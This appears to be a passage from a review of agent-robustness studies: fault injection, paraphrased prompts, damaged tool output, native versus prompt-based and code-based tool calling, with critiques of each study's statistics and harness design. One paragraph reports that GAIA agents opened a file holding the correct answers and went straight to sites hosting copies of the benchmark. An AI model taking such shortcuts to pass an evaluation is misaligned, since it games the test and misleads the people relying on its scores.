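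Each benchmark had a single harness, which the authors call a scaffold. The τ-bench harness presents the tools and parses structured calls. The GAIA harness runs a ReAct-style loop. For each benchmark, the authors compared a clean condition with three disturbed ones:

- **Faults.** The injector selects 20 per cent of calls for a time-out, a server error or another failure.
- **Environment changes.** Data and tools keep their meaning but change their form. In τ-bench, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and an extra layer surrounds each reply. In GAIA, the changes also affect the wording of the question.
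- **Paraphrased prompts.** GPT-4o rewrites each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The protocol calls for five versions of each task.

For each condition, the authors calculate

robustness ratio = min(disturbed score / clean score, 1)

This is the retention ratio with a ceiling of 1. An agent's robustness score is the average of its three ratios.

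### What the cap hides

With the cap, an agent that solves 60 per cent of tasks without faults and 66 per cent with them gets the same ratio as one that stays at 60. The authors want to measure loss, and a gain under faults is usually chance. However, the cap removes chance gains and keeps chance losses, which lowers the average ratio. Suppose that faults have no effect on an agent and that its measured ratio has a standard error of 0.06. Repeated measurements would average 1 without the cap and about 0.98 with it. Small losses in an average of capped ratios are therefore weak evidence of fragility.

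Chance matters here because τ-bench has so few tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a clean score of 79.5 per cent and an environment ratio of 0.919. That is an average of 20.7 out of 26 tasks solved in the clean runs and 19 after the changes, so the apparent 8 per cent loss is 1.7 tasks. If the score after the changes comes from one run, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 tasks, given how much GPT-5.5's results varied between clean runs. GPT-5.2 also lost 1.7 tasks, but it started from 15.7, so its ratio is lower, at 0.894 (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

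The group may have used fewer runs for these models than the five per task that the paper describes. A score of 79.5 per cent is impossible with five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 attempts, where the nearest possible scores are 79.2 and 80.0. It fits 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs. GPT-5.2's clean score and both models' consistency figures also fit three runs.

The cap also hides disturbances that make a task easier. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase, "whats the population of paris", gives away the first two steps. Without the cap, a ratio above 1 would have drawn attention to such cases.

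### How many faults reached the agents

According to the study's published pseudocode, the injector does not pass on a fault as soon as it selects a call. It first retries the call itself, up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. If one attempt succeeds, the agent receives the normal result after a delay of at most half a second or so. The agent sees a fault only when all three attempts fail:

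0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2 per cent of calls therefore return a fault. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter at least one fault in 19 per cent of its tasks, compared with 89 per cent if the injector passed on every fault it selected. According to the accompanying text, the *agent* may retry, which would test its behaviour, but in the pseudocode the retries happen silently, before the agent receives anything, and this makes any model look more robust.

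The mix of faults is also mild. Time-outs, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90 per cent of the faults, and an agent can see that each of these is a failure. Partial, malformed and empty replies make up the other 10 per cent, so an agent would receive one in roughly 0.2 per cent of its calls. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how models handle bad data that arrives with no sign of an error.

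GPT-5.2's result on GAIA does not fit this arithmetic well. Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives it a fault ratio of 0.62, meaning its score fell from 33.2 to about 20.6 per cent. That drop is more than three standard errors, even if the disturbed score comes from a single run of the 165 questions. With faults in 2.1 per cent of calls, GPT-5.2 would have to make about 23 calls per task, and fail every task in which it met a fault, to lose that much. It may have done so on GAIA's long tasks, or the code the group ran may have passed on more faults than the pseudocode implies.

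### Results by disturbance and by model

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives the ratios for every agent. Averaged over all 15, they are:

| Average capped ratio | τ-bench | GAIA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Environment changes | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On GAIA, ten agents have a fault ratio of 1.00, and only GPT-5.2 falls below 0.95. Prompt ratios on the same benchmark range from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the models handle technical failures well but are less robust to changes in wording.

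This result is less surprising given how many tasks each condition affects. Every task in the prompt condition has a rewritten request, whereas most tasks in the fault condition may have contained no visible fault. The paraphrases may also have lost information. In one example, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, a customer's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me---three total". An agent that then books no checked baggage has arguably read the request correctly. GPT-4o was told to preserve all information, but the described filter removes only formatting debris and very short versions. GAIA is especially vulnerable because it accepts only one answer, and a dropped detail can change what that answer should be.

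The authors suggest another reason for the gap between the benchmarks. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to a small set of valid calls. In GAIA, a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a different web search, and the error grows from there.

Robustness is barely related to accuracy. The agent with the highest robustness score on the dashboard, 0.99, solves 50.3 per cent of tasks. The least accurate agent solves 16.7 per cent and has a perfect fault ratio. Two of the strongest agents solve 79.0 and 80.0 per cent, with fault ratios of 0.95 and 1.00, so either would finish far more work during an outage than the agent with the best robustness score. The dashboard does not list scores under injected faults, which would show this difference.

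### The trend over two years of releases

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability, which they measure as an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They name robustness on GAIA as one of the exceptions, where newer models improved noticeably.

The two OpenAI models show what such an improvement looks like. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

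| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score (%) | 33.2 | 62.8 | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Fault ratio | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment ratio | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prompt ratio | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5 is better or equal in every row except environment changes on GAIA. Its weakness is consistency on GAIA, which Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 scores at 0.61, against 0.84 on τ-bench. This lowers its overall reliability. The study could not have found much progress on faults, because most agents already score 1.00 and a harsher test would be needed to tell later models apart. The authors acknowledge this ceiling and call for benchmarks with more varied disturbances, such as database migrations and new interface versions.

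### What the Princeton scaffold contributes

Rabanser and colleagues say that they used one well-performing scaffold per benchmark and that other scaffolds "could yield qualitatively different reliability profiles". They plan to extend the evaluation to Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

Using a single scaffold gives every model the same setup, but that setup can suit some models better than others. The group ran OpenAI's models through the older Chat Completions interface, although OpenAI publishes a guide for moving to the newer one. Those models may therefore score higher in the setup OpenAI now favours.

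The paper finds no clear relationship between robustness on GAIA and the difficulty of the question, and infers that robustness may be more a property of a model's architecture or training than of its reasoning on a particular task. The design doesn't support this inference, because the scaffold, like the model, was the same at every level of difficulty. If the injector's hidden retries absorb most faults on easy and hard questions alike, robustness will look independent of difficulty whatever the model contributes.

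The dashboard documents how much a scaffold can interfere with an agent's results. Before the final version of the paper, the group found that its GAIA agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The audit also found ordinary defects, such as a missing software import in the scaffold that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file.

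A task that always fails because of a missing import lowers the clean and disturbed scores together, so the retention ratio stays roughly the same. An answer left in a local file can raise the ratio, because the agent can still read the file when its search tool is down. The group has fixed these leaks, but other benchmarks that report only a ratio could have similar ones, and high retention would then be a misleading sign of robustness.

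### ToolRobustBench: damaged results and no second call

Zheng and colleagues built 40 tools instead of using live services. Each tool, such as a route planner or an invoice lookup, always returns the same output for the same input. The main experiment uses 16 of them and 48 starting tasks. In one task, a user wants to get from a hotel to an exhibition centre by metro and asks for the route, "not just the time". The correct tool is calculate_route, and the trap is a similar tool that only estimates travel time.

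The benchmark disturbs four stages of a call. Interface changes give the tools obscure names or vaguer descriptions, or add other tools that are easily confused with them. Changes to the user's request make it indirect, incomplete, cluttered or contradictory. Output changes alter what the tool returns, and runtime changes simulate outages, conflicting attempts and unclear error messages. Each kind comes in light, medium and heavy versions. Unlike the Princeton study, the benchmark disturbs every task in a disturbed condition.

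In the last two groups, the model makes its call, receives the altered result and must then give a final decision. It cannot repeat the call or try another tool. The test measures how well a model interprets one altered result, which is only part of how an agent would handle it.

| Model | Clean score | Interface | Request | Output | Runtime | Overall disturbed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
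| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 0.72 |
| Qwen Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 | 0.72 |
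| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 0.69 |

All seven models do worst with damaged output, where success averages 45.5 per cent. The average is 68.8 per cent with runtime faults, 77.3 with altered requests and 91.8 with interface changes. Average success also falls with severity, from 97.9 per cent on clean tasks to 86.9 with light disturbances, 72.4 with medium ones and 49.1 with heavy ones.

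DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks sixth by disturbed score, fourth by retention and third by points lost, because its clean score is low. That low score comes from the output group, where the model solved only 75.0 per cent of the clean tasks. It solved between 97.9 and 100 per cent in the other three groups, even though all four apparently used the same 48 tasks. The extra decision after the call seems to have caused failures even without injected faults. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through different providers, and they name compatibility between these services as a remaining source of variation, so some of the 31.9 per cent may reflect the response format.

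The 1.7-point gap between the top two models is also small. It would be only about 1.3 standard errors even if all 2,016 disturbed tests per model were independent, and they are not fully independent because they all derive from 48 tasks.

### Whether the damaged results were recoverable

The hardest single disturbance removes evidence from the tool's reply. The models gave the expected answer in only 14.2 per cent of these cases, which raises the question of whether anyone could have done better. To find out, a human annotator judged whether the answer could still be recovered from 60 of the damaged replies:

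| Severity | Human: fully or partly recoverable | Solved by at least one of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 100% | 47.9% |
| Medium | 70% | 52.1% |
| Heavy | 35% | 2.1% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. This holds for the light version, where the models clearly missed answers that were there, but not for the heavy one. The annotator could not recover even part of the answer in 65 per cent of the heavy cases, and a partial answer would not have passed the test anyway. In those cases, a model that replied that the information was missing would have behaved well but scored zero. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which Zheng and colleagues discuss as related work, avoids this problem by using only user and tool noise that leaves a task solvable.

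The main finding holds despite the objection. Excluding the evidence-loss cases raises the average for damaged output from 45.5 to about 56 per cent, still well below the 68.8 per cent for runtime faults.

The runtime score is strict because a model passes only if it correctly reports the status of the call, the type of failure, whether a retry makes sense and the final result. Models were right about retrying in 94.9 per cent of cases and about the type of failure in 91.7 per cent, but about the final result in only 73.8 per cent. An agent that can call again mainly needs to know whether to retry, so many of the runtime failures might have ended well in a longer task.

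### Interface wording and combined faults

In two small experiments with GPT-5.4 mini, Zheng and colleagues changed the wording of the setup. The model solved 21 of 30 tasks with obscured tool names, and all 30 when they added a plain alias next to each name. On 30 tasks with altered requests, it solved 21 both with and without an instruction to reason step by step about the parameters. They had predicted both outcomes from their error labels, which traced the failures to choosing the wrong tool. For a developer, the first result means that a poor interface score may be easier to fix in the tool's description than in the model.

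The researchers also combined disturbances in pairs. At medium severity, average success fell to 44.8 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for the harder disturbance of each pair alone. At heavy severity, the figures were 20.0 and 29.2 per cent. The researchers interpret these gaps as negative interactions, but two independent disturbances would also lower success more than one. Multiplying the average success rates of the two disturbances gives a rough expectation of 55 per cent at medium severity and 21 per cent at heavy severity. The medium pairs fell about ten points below this estimate, while the heavy pairs almost matched it.

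### Where the studies agree

| | Lewandowska | Princeton | ToolRobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent sees a fault | 30% of calls | About 2% of calls, by the pseudocode | Every disturbed task |
| Can it call again? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical fault | Errors, bad data or lost tools | Explicit, temporary errors | Bad data or unclear errors |
| Hardest condition | Changes in the tools | Paraphrased requests | Damaged output |

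The evidence consistently shows that models cope better with explicit failures than with replies that look normal but are wrong or incomplete. The three older models Lewandowska tested all recovered more often from execution errors than from semantic anomalies, and all seven models in ToolRobustBench did better with runtime faults than with damaged output. The Princeton results are compatible with this, since nine tenths of the faults were explicit and most agents performed no worse. They are not independent support, because the study did not score damaged data separately.

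The fault rate can account for much of the difference between the Princeton ratios and Lewandowska's. Both studies tested GPT-4 Turbo, and its results could differ without any change in the model. In Lewandowska's study, it kept 82 per cent of its clean score with faults in 30 per cent of calls. In the Princeton study, it kept at least 95 per cent on GAIA, as did every other agent except GPT-5.2.

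Results differ more sharply when the fault changes the form of a tool's reply. The Princeton group renamed fields and wrapped replies in an extra layer, and its τ-bench agents kept 92 per cent of their clean score. ToolRobustBench makes very similar changes, renaming fields, reordering them or changing how they are nested, but average success there was 46.0 per cent. The models differ, but a gap this large is probably due more to how success is defined. A τ-bench agent has to understand the reply well enough to make the right change to a booking. In ToolRobustBench, the model has to restore the expected result from the altered reply, so it could fail if it understood the data but reported it in the wrong form.

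The studies also differ on reworded requests, though less than their headline results suggest. ToolRobustBench's request changes go well beyond paraphrase, since they include contradictions and missing details. Its light versions are closer to the Princeton condition. With these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97.4 per cent of tasks, down from 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 90.1 per cent, down from 95.8. These scores are closer to the better Princeton results on τ-bench than to those on GAIA, where the steps to an answer are not fixed and small misreadings can lead to larger errors.

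There is no agreed ranking of models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both 2026 studies. In ToolRobustBench, Pro leads Flash by 2.8 points overall but trails by 1.1 points on runtime faults. The Princeton fault ratios do not fully rank the other models either, because more than half of the agents share the maximum score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best result in ToolRobustBench, but the Princeton group did not test it.

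## Native function calling against tools described in the prompt

Neither of the 2026 fault-injection studies compared native function calling with prompt-based tool calling. Lei and colleagues compared them in MCPVerse and found that the effect depends on the number of tools. With only the few tools a task needs, nine of ten models scored about the same either way. With more than 220 tools, five of six models did worse when the definitions were in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse with prompt-based calling at both tool counts.

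In two other studies, however, many models chose or called tools more accurately in plain language or program code than through native function calling. All of these experiments measured clean scores, without injected faults, so they show how much the interface can change the starting point of a robustness measure but not how it changes the retention ratio.

### MCPVerse with few and many tools

The 552 tools in MCPVerse come from 65 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software. Each server offers a group of related tools, such as file operations or flight searches. In Oracle mode, the agent gets only the servers that human annotators considered necessary for the task. Standard mode offers 32 servers with more than 220 tools, whose definitions take up about 44,000 tokens. Max-Scale mode offers all 65 servers.

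For prompt-based calling, Lei and colleagues wrote one system prompt for all models. It tells the model to answer with a list of calls in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the harness returns each result between tags. The success rates were:

| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, prompt | Change | Many tools, native | Many tools, prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
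| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.28 | 35.55 | −26.7 | 62.36 | 15.10 | −47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.80 | 45.79 | −1.0 | 32.23 | 24.92 | −7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.64 | 55.05 | −1.6 | 52.13 | 41.43 | −10.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.82 | 49.66 | +4.8 | 53.18 | 37.99 | −15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.12 | 45.49 | +3.4 | 37.74 | 26.94 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.65 | 28.86 | +1.2 | 18.88 | 20.67 | +1.8 |
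| GPT-4o | 42.13 | 42.43 | +0.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 68.06 | 68.28 | +0.2 | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.41 | 60.57 | +1.2 | – | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.00 | 52.68 | −2.3 | – | – | – |

With 250 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is about 4.4 points. With few tools, only Claude's loss is much larger than that. With many tools, the losses of 10 to 15 points are more than twice the standard error, but DeepSeek-V3-0324's loss of 7 points could still be due to chance.

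The interface also changes how models rank. Among the six models that Lei and colleagues tested both ways with many tools, Claude comes first with native calls and last when the tools are described in a shared prompt.

The two conditions may differ in more than the interface. The system prompt for prompt-based calling includes advice to try other methods when one fails and to retry after connection problems, and it states that an answer exists. The published outline of the native loop starts with the user's task and includes no such advice. If the native runs lacked it, the prompt-based runs had extra help, and the prompt-based interface itself may lower performance more than the table suggests. The difference would matter even more in a fault-injection test, because advice to retry directly affects the behaviour being measured.

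The number of tools can also affect whether an agent recovers from an error. In one task, Claude entered text where a tool required a true-or-false value, and received an authorisation error. It gave up when it had few tools, but when it had many, it made the same mistake, then switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task. A tester who offers only the necessary tools removes such alternatives and may make an agent look less robust than it would be in use.

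### Why Claude did badly with the shared prompt

Lei and colleagues attribute Claude's losses to a mismatch between their call format and the one Claude was trained on. They report a hallucination rate of more than 70 per cent, and say Claude often invented the tool's reply although the prompt told it not to. They don't say whether the rate is a share of tasks or of calls.

They did not test this explanation. They used a single template, and a test would need at least one more, preferably close to the format Anthropic uses. If Claude's score recovered with that template, the explanation would be much stronger.

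The harness may also have contributed. A native call ends Claude's turn, but with a plain text format a model can keep writing after its call, and this prompt had already shown what a tool result looks like. A harness can prevent invented results by cutting off the text where a result would begin, but Lei and colleagues do not mention doing this. Both explanations could be true, since a model trained on this format would probably have learned to stop by itself.

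Claude's loss grew from 27 to 47 points even though the format was the same with few and many tools, so a format mismatch alone does not explain the increase. Other models also handled the format well with few tools and did worse only with many. Limited context (the amount of text a model can process at once) is unlikely to be the main reason, because Qwen3-235B-2507, which lost the most after Claude, can process a million tokens. It may be harder to find the right tool in a long list when the definitions are in an unfamiliar form, but nobody has tested this separately.

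Invented results would also distort a fault-injection test. If a model writes a tool's reply itself and continues without waiting for the real one, an injected fault may have no effect on it. The agent would have a low clean score but could still have a retention ratio near 1. Testers who use prompt-based calling should therefore check how often the model waited for the real result.

### How a limit on tools changed GPT-5's rank

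GPT-5 had the highest score of all 12 models in Oracle mode but came tenth in Standard mode. Lei and colleagues explain that OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools for GPT-5, so they put the definitions in the prompt instead. (Their main results table lists no such limit for this model.) The number of tools and the interface therefore changed together:

| GPT-5 | Few tools | Many tools |
|---|---|---|
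| Native | 68.1 | not run |
| Prompt | 68.3 | 23.4 |

The interface made no difference when there were few tools. With prompt-based calling, GPT-5's score fell by about 45 points when more tools were added, while the scores of the six models tested in all four conditions fell by between 8 and 21. Kimi-K2, which had the same limit as GPT-5, lost 44 points and solved none of the hardest tasks in Standard mode.

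GPT-5's rank depends on its missing native function-calling score. If prompt-based calling lowered its score with many tools by 10.7 points, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, its native score would have been about 34, placing it eighth. If the drop was 47.3 points, as it was for Claude, GPT-5 would have scored about 71 and come first. The published rank of tenth therefore applies to GPT-5 with this workaround and is weak evidence of how well the model handles many tools.

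A further experiment supports this. Each model described the servers it needed, and the harness loaded the five closest matches. GPT-5 scored 45.0, nearly double its score in Standard mode. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus scored 39.8 and Qwen3-235B-2507 scored 39.4, both lower than in Standard mode.

Some other entries in the paper are unreliable. GPT-4o in Standard mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Max-Scale mode have identical scores overall and at each difficulty level, so one set was almost certainly copied by mistake. In the table for the retrieval experiment, Claude's Oracle and Standard scores are those of Qwen3-235B-2507.

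For large sets of tools, developers now also offer tool search, in which the model starts with a short list and loads full definitions only when it needs them. OpenAI supports this from GPT-5.4 onwards. Anthropic recommends its own version for sets of ten or more tools, or when definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, and MCPVerse's Standard mode is far above both thresholds. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*, OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks with 36 servers and found that it used 47 per cent fewer tokens than loading every definition, with the same accuracy. The recommended setup for MCPVerse's tasks would now differ from both interfaces that Lei and colleagues compared.

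### Yes-or-no answers in plain language

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, removed structured calls altogether. They described the tools in the prompt in ordinary language and asked the model to think about the request, then write each tool's name followed by "yes" or "no". A program ran the tools marked "yes", and a separate step produced the reply to the user. Averaged over ten models, the share of correct tool selections was 69.1 per cent with native calls and 87.5 per cent with this method.

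Lei and colleagues also compared native and prompt-based calling for four of these models, with very different results:

| Model | Native selection (%) | Plain-language selection (%) | Change | Change in MCPVerse with few tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 | +9 | −26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 | +6 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 78 | 95 | +17 | −1.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 | 90 | +50 | +1.2 |

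In Johnson and colleagues' test, Claude could choose correctly among seven or eight tools described in a prompt, even though it had to answer in a format that was probably not part of its tool training. But the test covered only a single reply, so Claude had no tool results to wait for or invent. Its problem in MCPVerse therefore probably arose more in the exchange of calls and results than in reading the definitions.

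Kimi-K2's gain of 50 points needs a different explanation, because Lei and colleagues found almost no difference between interfaces for this model. Johnson and colleagues ran the closed models through their developers' own services, but ran all the open models through one hosting company, Together AI. If the host's software lost or misread some of Kimi's structured calls, Kimi's native score would be too low. The same problem could partly explain why open models gained more on average (26.1 points) than closed ones (10.6 points). Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that developers of open models invest less in training for structured calls.

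The scoring may also have favoured the plain-language format. A model had to choose exactly the right set of tools in one reply, and 14 of the 32 test messages required several tools. On those messages, a model that called one tool and waited for its result before calling the next would fail, although it might finish the task in a normal loop. The plain-language format makes the model answer yes or no for every tool at once. Consistent with this, Johnson and colleagues found that native calls failed more often on messages that required several tools.

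The paper gives five possible reasons for the improvement, including shorter prompts, less attention to syntax and a reminder of each tool just before the choice. Its design changes all of these together, so it can't show which ones matter. The gain was still 15.4 points after GPT-5-nano had reworded the prompts and tool descriptions, so it does not depend entirely on one wording. However, the test did not require models to fill in any parameters, so it would not catch a customer service agent that selects the correct refund tool but enters the wrong order number.

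### Developers' own measurements

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that native function calling raised GPT-4.1's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by 2 per cent compared with writing the tool definitions into the prompt. OpenAI explains that native calling keeps the model closer to the conditions of its training. OpenAI's published setup for this benchmark has only one tool, so the small difference agrees with the MCPVerse results for few tools. The difference could also be due to chance. With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about 3 points, and OpenAI does not report how many runs it made.

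The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1's score on the same benchmark rose by close to 20 per cent when the prompt also told it to keep going until it had solved the problem, to use its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives nearly the opposite advice for a later model. It recommends removing repeated instructions and examples, and reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of internal coding tests. A tester who uses one prompt for both models may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage, even if both use native calls.

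Two native interfaces can also produce different scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports that GPT-5's score on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 73.9 to 78.2 per cent when OpenAI switched from Chat Completions to the newer Responses interface and passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. That 4.3-point gain is larger than most of the differences between native and prompt-based calling with few tools in MCPVerse. The Princeton group's clean scores for OpenAI's reasoning models also came from Chat Completions and may be too low by a similar amount, although the group used τ-bench's airline tasks.

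*Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform* (Wu, 2025) reports Anthropic's results for two additions to the native interface. Tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent, and in a separate test, examples placed beside the tool definitions raised accuracy from 72 to 90 per cent. If these gains carry over to other tasks, a test that forbids worked examples could understate how well Claude performs in the setup that Anthropic recommends. However, Anthropic chose the tests and has an interest in promoting the features.

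### Calling tools through code

Developers can now also let a model write a program that calls tools. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how the model writes JavaScript that calls several tools, passes data between them and returns a short result. OpenAI introduced this with GPT-5.6, and its *Model guidance* also lists it for GPT-6.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar method with native JSON calls, using 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 309 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of whether models produce correct tool calls. In the code condition, the system prompt lists each tool as a Python function. The model writes a script and sends it through a single native tool that runs it, so the method combines definitions in the prompt with a native call.

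Ten of the 14 models scored higher with code, one scored the same and three scored lower. The average was slightly lower with code, at 77.0 per cent compared with 78.6, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each lost between 20 and 27 points, while the other 11 models gained 4.3 points on average. The largest gains were 10.6 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the other gains were less than twice the standard error of about 3 points.

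The three models failed because they wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a line break, so any script of more than one line crashed. Patel and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the models' capability and argue that the prompt can't be the cause, because GPT-5-nano wrote working scripts with it. GPT-5-nano's success shows that the failure depends on the model, but a different setup might still prevent it.

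In a second experiment, with 52 tasks that required chains of calls, GPT-5.4-mini scored 80.8 per cent with code and 76.9 with JSON, and GPT-4o lost only 6 points. The published example from that experiment passes the script directly to a Python tool, while the example from the main test puts it inside a shell command. The extra layer of quotation marks may have caused many of the errors in the main test. GPT-4.1 failed in both experiments, so the change did not help every model.

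Patel and colleagues also conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but the models' release dates do not fit this well. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did better with code than with JSON, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, failed with code. GPT-5.4 came out in the same month as GPT-5.4-mini and gained 2.6 points with code.

In another experiment, they added irrelevant tools until each prompt contained 128 tool definitions. Average accuracy fell from 83.6 to 81.3 per cent with JSON and rose from 72.6 to 78.1 per cent with code. They present this as evidence that code is robust to a crowded context, but JSON was still more accurate with all 128 tools. Much of code's gain came from the models with the line-break problem, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which rose from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent.

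Code had a clearer advantage when a task required many calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required calls in every test with up to 70 calls, in 75 per cent of tests with 72, and in none with 100. With code, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with either method, so the limit on JSON calls depends on the model.

These results don't measure how well agents recover from faults when they call tools through code. The tools in the study only return the inputs they receive, and the harness stops after one script. In one task, the model must find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The script in the published example calls the circumference tool, but then calculates the value itself and passes that to the next tool. If a tester corrupted the first tool's result, the score would stay the same, and the agent would look perfectly robust because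 it never used that result.

In OpenAI's version, the tools return real data, but the model must decide how to handle failures before they occur. OpenAI's suggested prompt limits retries and asks for a clear failure message if a result is still missing. A fault-injection test would measure how well the model anticipates faults when it writes the program, whereas a test with direct calls measures how it responds once it sees them. Damaged data is a particular risk because a program can process an impossible price without the model reading it. OpenAI recommends direct calls when the format of a tool's result isn't known in advance. It also advises developers to start with direct calls as a baseline and compare both methods on the same tasks, including retries and recovery.

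## One shared prompt with each provider's own tool interface

A benchmark can give every model the same task text while letting each one call tools through its developer's native interface. This avoids the kind of performance loss that Claude Sonnet 4 had with MCPVerse's shared call format. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on 1,000 tasks. This design is fairer to models trained on different formats, but the scores still depend heavily on settings that all the models share. OpenAI's o3 Pro passed only 44.5 per cent of the tasks, partly because it often answered without using its tools. Nobody has published a test of whether adding one instruction would change that.

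### What MCP-Atlas holds equal

The tasks use 220 tools on 36 real servers. For each task, the harness gives the agent 10 to 25 tools, including plausible distractors. In one example, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and the start date and location of the user's own most engaging campaign. The agent has to find the paper with a search tool and the campaign in a Notion database. GLM-4.5 found the paper, but it looked for the campaign in the wrong data store, never tried Notion, and told the user that it couldn't find any campaign data.

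A judge model compares each final answer with a list of claims that a correct answer must contain. It scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. One GLM-4.5 answer got two of five claims right and failed with an average of 0.4.

Every model receives the same request and the same tools, and can make up to 100 calls. The harness allows each model up to five retries per task and adds a summary of tool errors to the model's context. Bandi and colleagues wrote no prompts or examples for individual models. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, reports that it added no "behavior-shaping system prompt."

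The harness runs each model through the native interface its provider recommends, such as OpenAI's Responses interface. Each provider adds its own wording to the tool definitions, so the models do not receive identical prompts. This matters little to someone who will use a closed model through the same interface, but makes it harder to attribute a score to the model alone. The open GLM and Kimi models ran through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, whose software may also have affected their results.

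Reasoning settings also differed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran at very high or maximum effort, while o3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at their defaults and finished last. The default setting cannot fully explain their low ranking, because GLM-5.1 also used its default and came fifth.

MCP-Atlas injects no faults, but its tools fail naturally because many depend on live services. These failures are realistic, but the testers do not control how many each model encounters, since a service may be down during one model's run and working during another's. There is also no separate clean score, so nobody can calculate a retention ratio.

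### How new shared settings changed the ranking

In April 2026, Scale AI replaced the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and changed the limit from 20 turns to the 100-call limit. The turn limit had allowed more calls to models that made several at once. For example, a model that made five calls per turn could make 100 in total, compared with 20 for a model that made one per turn.

Bandi and colleagues had published results under the old settings, which allow a comparison for four models:

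| Model | Old settings | New settings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3 | 69.8 | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 70.3 | +16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8 | 59.5 | +15.7 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6 | 44.5 | +0.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 8.2 points before the change and trailed it by 0.5 afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro went from almost level to 15 points apart. Several things changed at once, so the table cannot show which mattered most. The new judge alone probably does not explain gains of 16 points, since the three judges that Bandi and colleagues later compared differed by at most 4.6 points on any model. For o3 Pro, the reasoning setting also changed from high to default, which may have reduced its gain.

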